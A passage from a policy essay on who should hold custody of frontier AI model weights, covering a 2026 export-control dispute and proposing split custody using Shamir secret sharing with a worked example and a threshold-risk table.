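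Two weeks later, in a letter described by Fortune (2026), the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic kept custody, and the government had a veto. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

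The current process is not transparent. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. The left-leaning Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group with quite different politics, had already called the June order behind it a de facto licensing regime. Just Security explains that a mandatory regime would have to be based on an existing law or a new one from Congress.

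Companies have good reason to comply anyway. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such threats give the state much of the power of custody without most of the responsibility. A published law with deadlines and appeals would let the government stop a dangerous model while making it harder to punish a company for its opinions.

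### Custody that nobody controls alone

Another possibility is to divide custody so that no company or agency can act alone. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated American-made Thor missiles in Britain, while American officers kept custody of the warheads. A launch required a key from an officer of each country.

Weights can have digital keys. The developer encrypts the file, which makes it useless without a long secret number, and then splits that number among several custodians. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose, for simplicity, that the secret number is 7 and that any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

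*y* = 7 + 4*x*

and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and therefore the 7. A single point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require three custodians, the developer uses a parabola instead of a line. Real systems use enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

Requiring more custodians to approve use of the key makes misuse harder, but it also raises the risk that too few will be available when the key is legitimately needed. Suppose there are five custodians, each with a 10% chance of being corrupt or hacked and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable when the key is needed for a good reason.

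| Custodians required | Chance that wrongdoers can get the key | Chance that legitimate users cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three is a sensible compromise, but these figures hold only if the custodians fail independently. One break-in might expose every part of the key if they all used the same cloud company, and so might one government order if they all lived under the same government.

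Dividing the key protects a stored file much better than a model in use. A computer has to load the decrypted weights into memory to answer a question, and whoever controls that computer might copy them. Some chips can restrict decryption to approved software, so custodians could approve each new version instead of each question. Split custody also needs inspectors, because the developer has the complete weights during training and could secretly keep a copy.

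Shared custody would slow research, since engineers change and test models every day, and it could delay an urgent security repair if the custodians disagreed. These delays are hard to justify for a model that matches what people can already download, but easier to accept for one that could cause a catastrophe if one person misused it.

Suppose Juniper, the hypothetical frontier model, were that dangerous. Its developer could keep serving the hospital and other approved customers without asking anyone. Three of five custodians would have to approve copying the weights to a new site, removing a safeguard or allowing a military use. Stopping the model should be easier than expanding its use, so any one custodian could pause a risky service for 72 hours, and two more would have to agree to a longer pause. By contrast, a single department's decision under the June 2026 export order kept Fable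 offline for almost three weeks.

The choice of custodians would then matter as much as the cryptography. A government that could appoint or dismiss three of the five would control Juniper alone, and so would a developer that paid the salaries of three. The developer, the regulator and the courts might each choose one custodian, and a university and an allied country might provide the other two.
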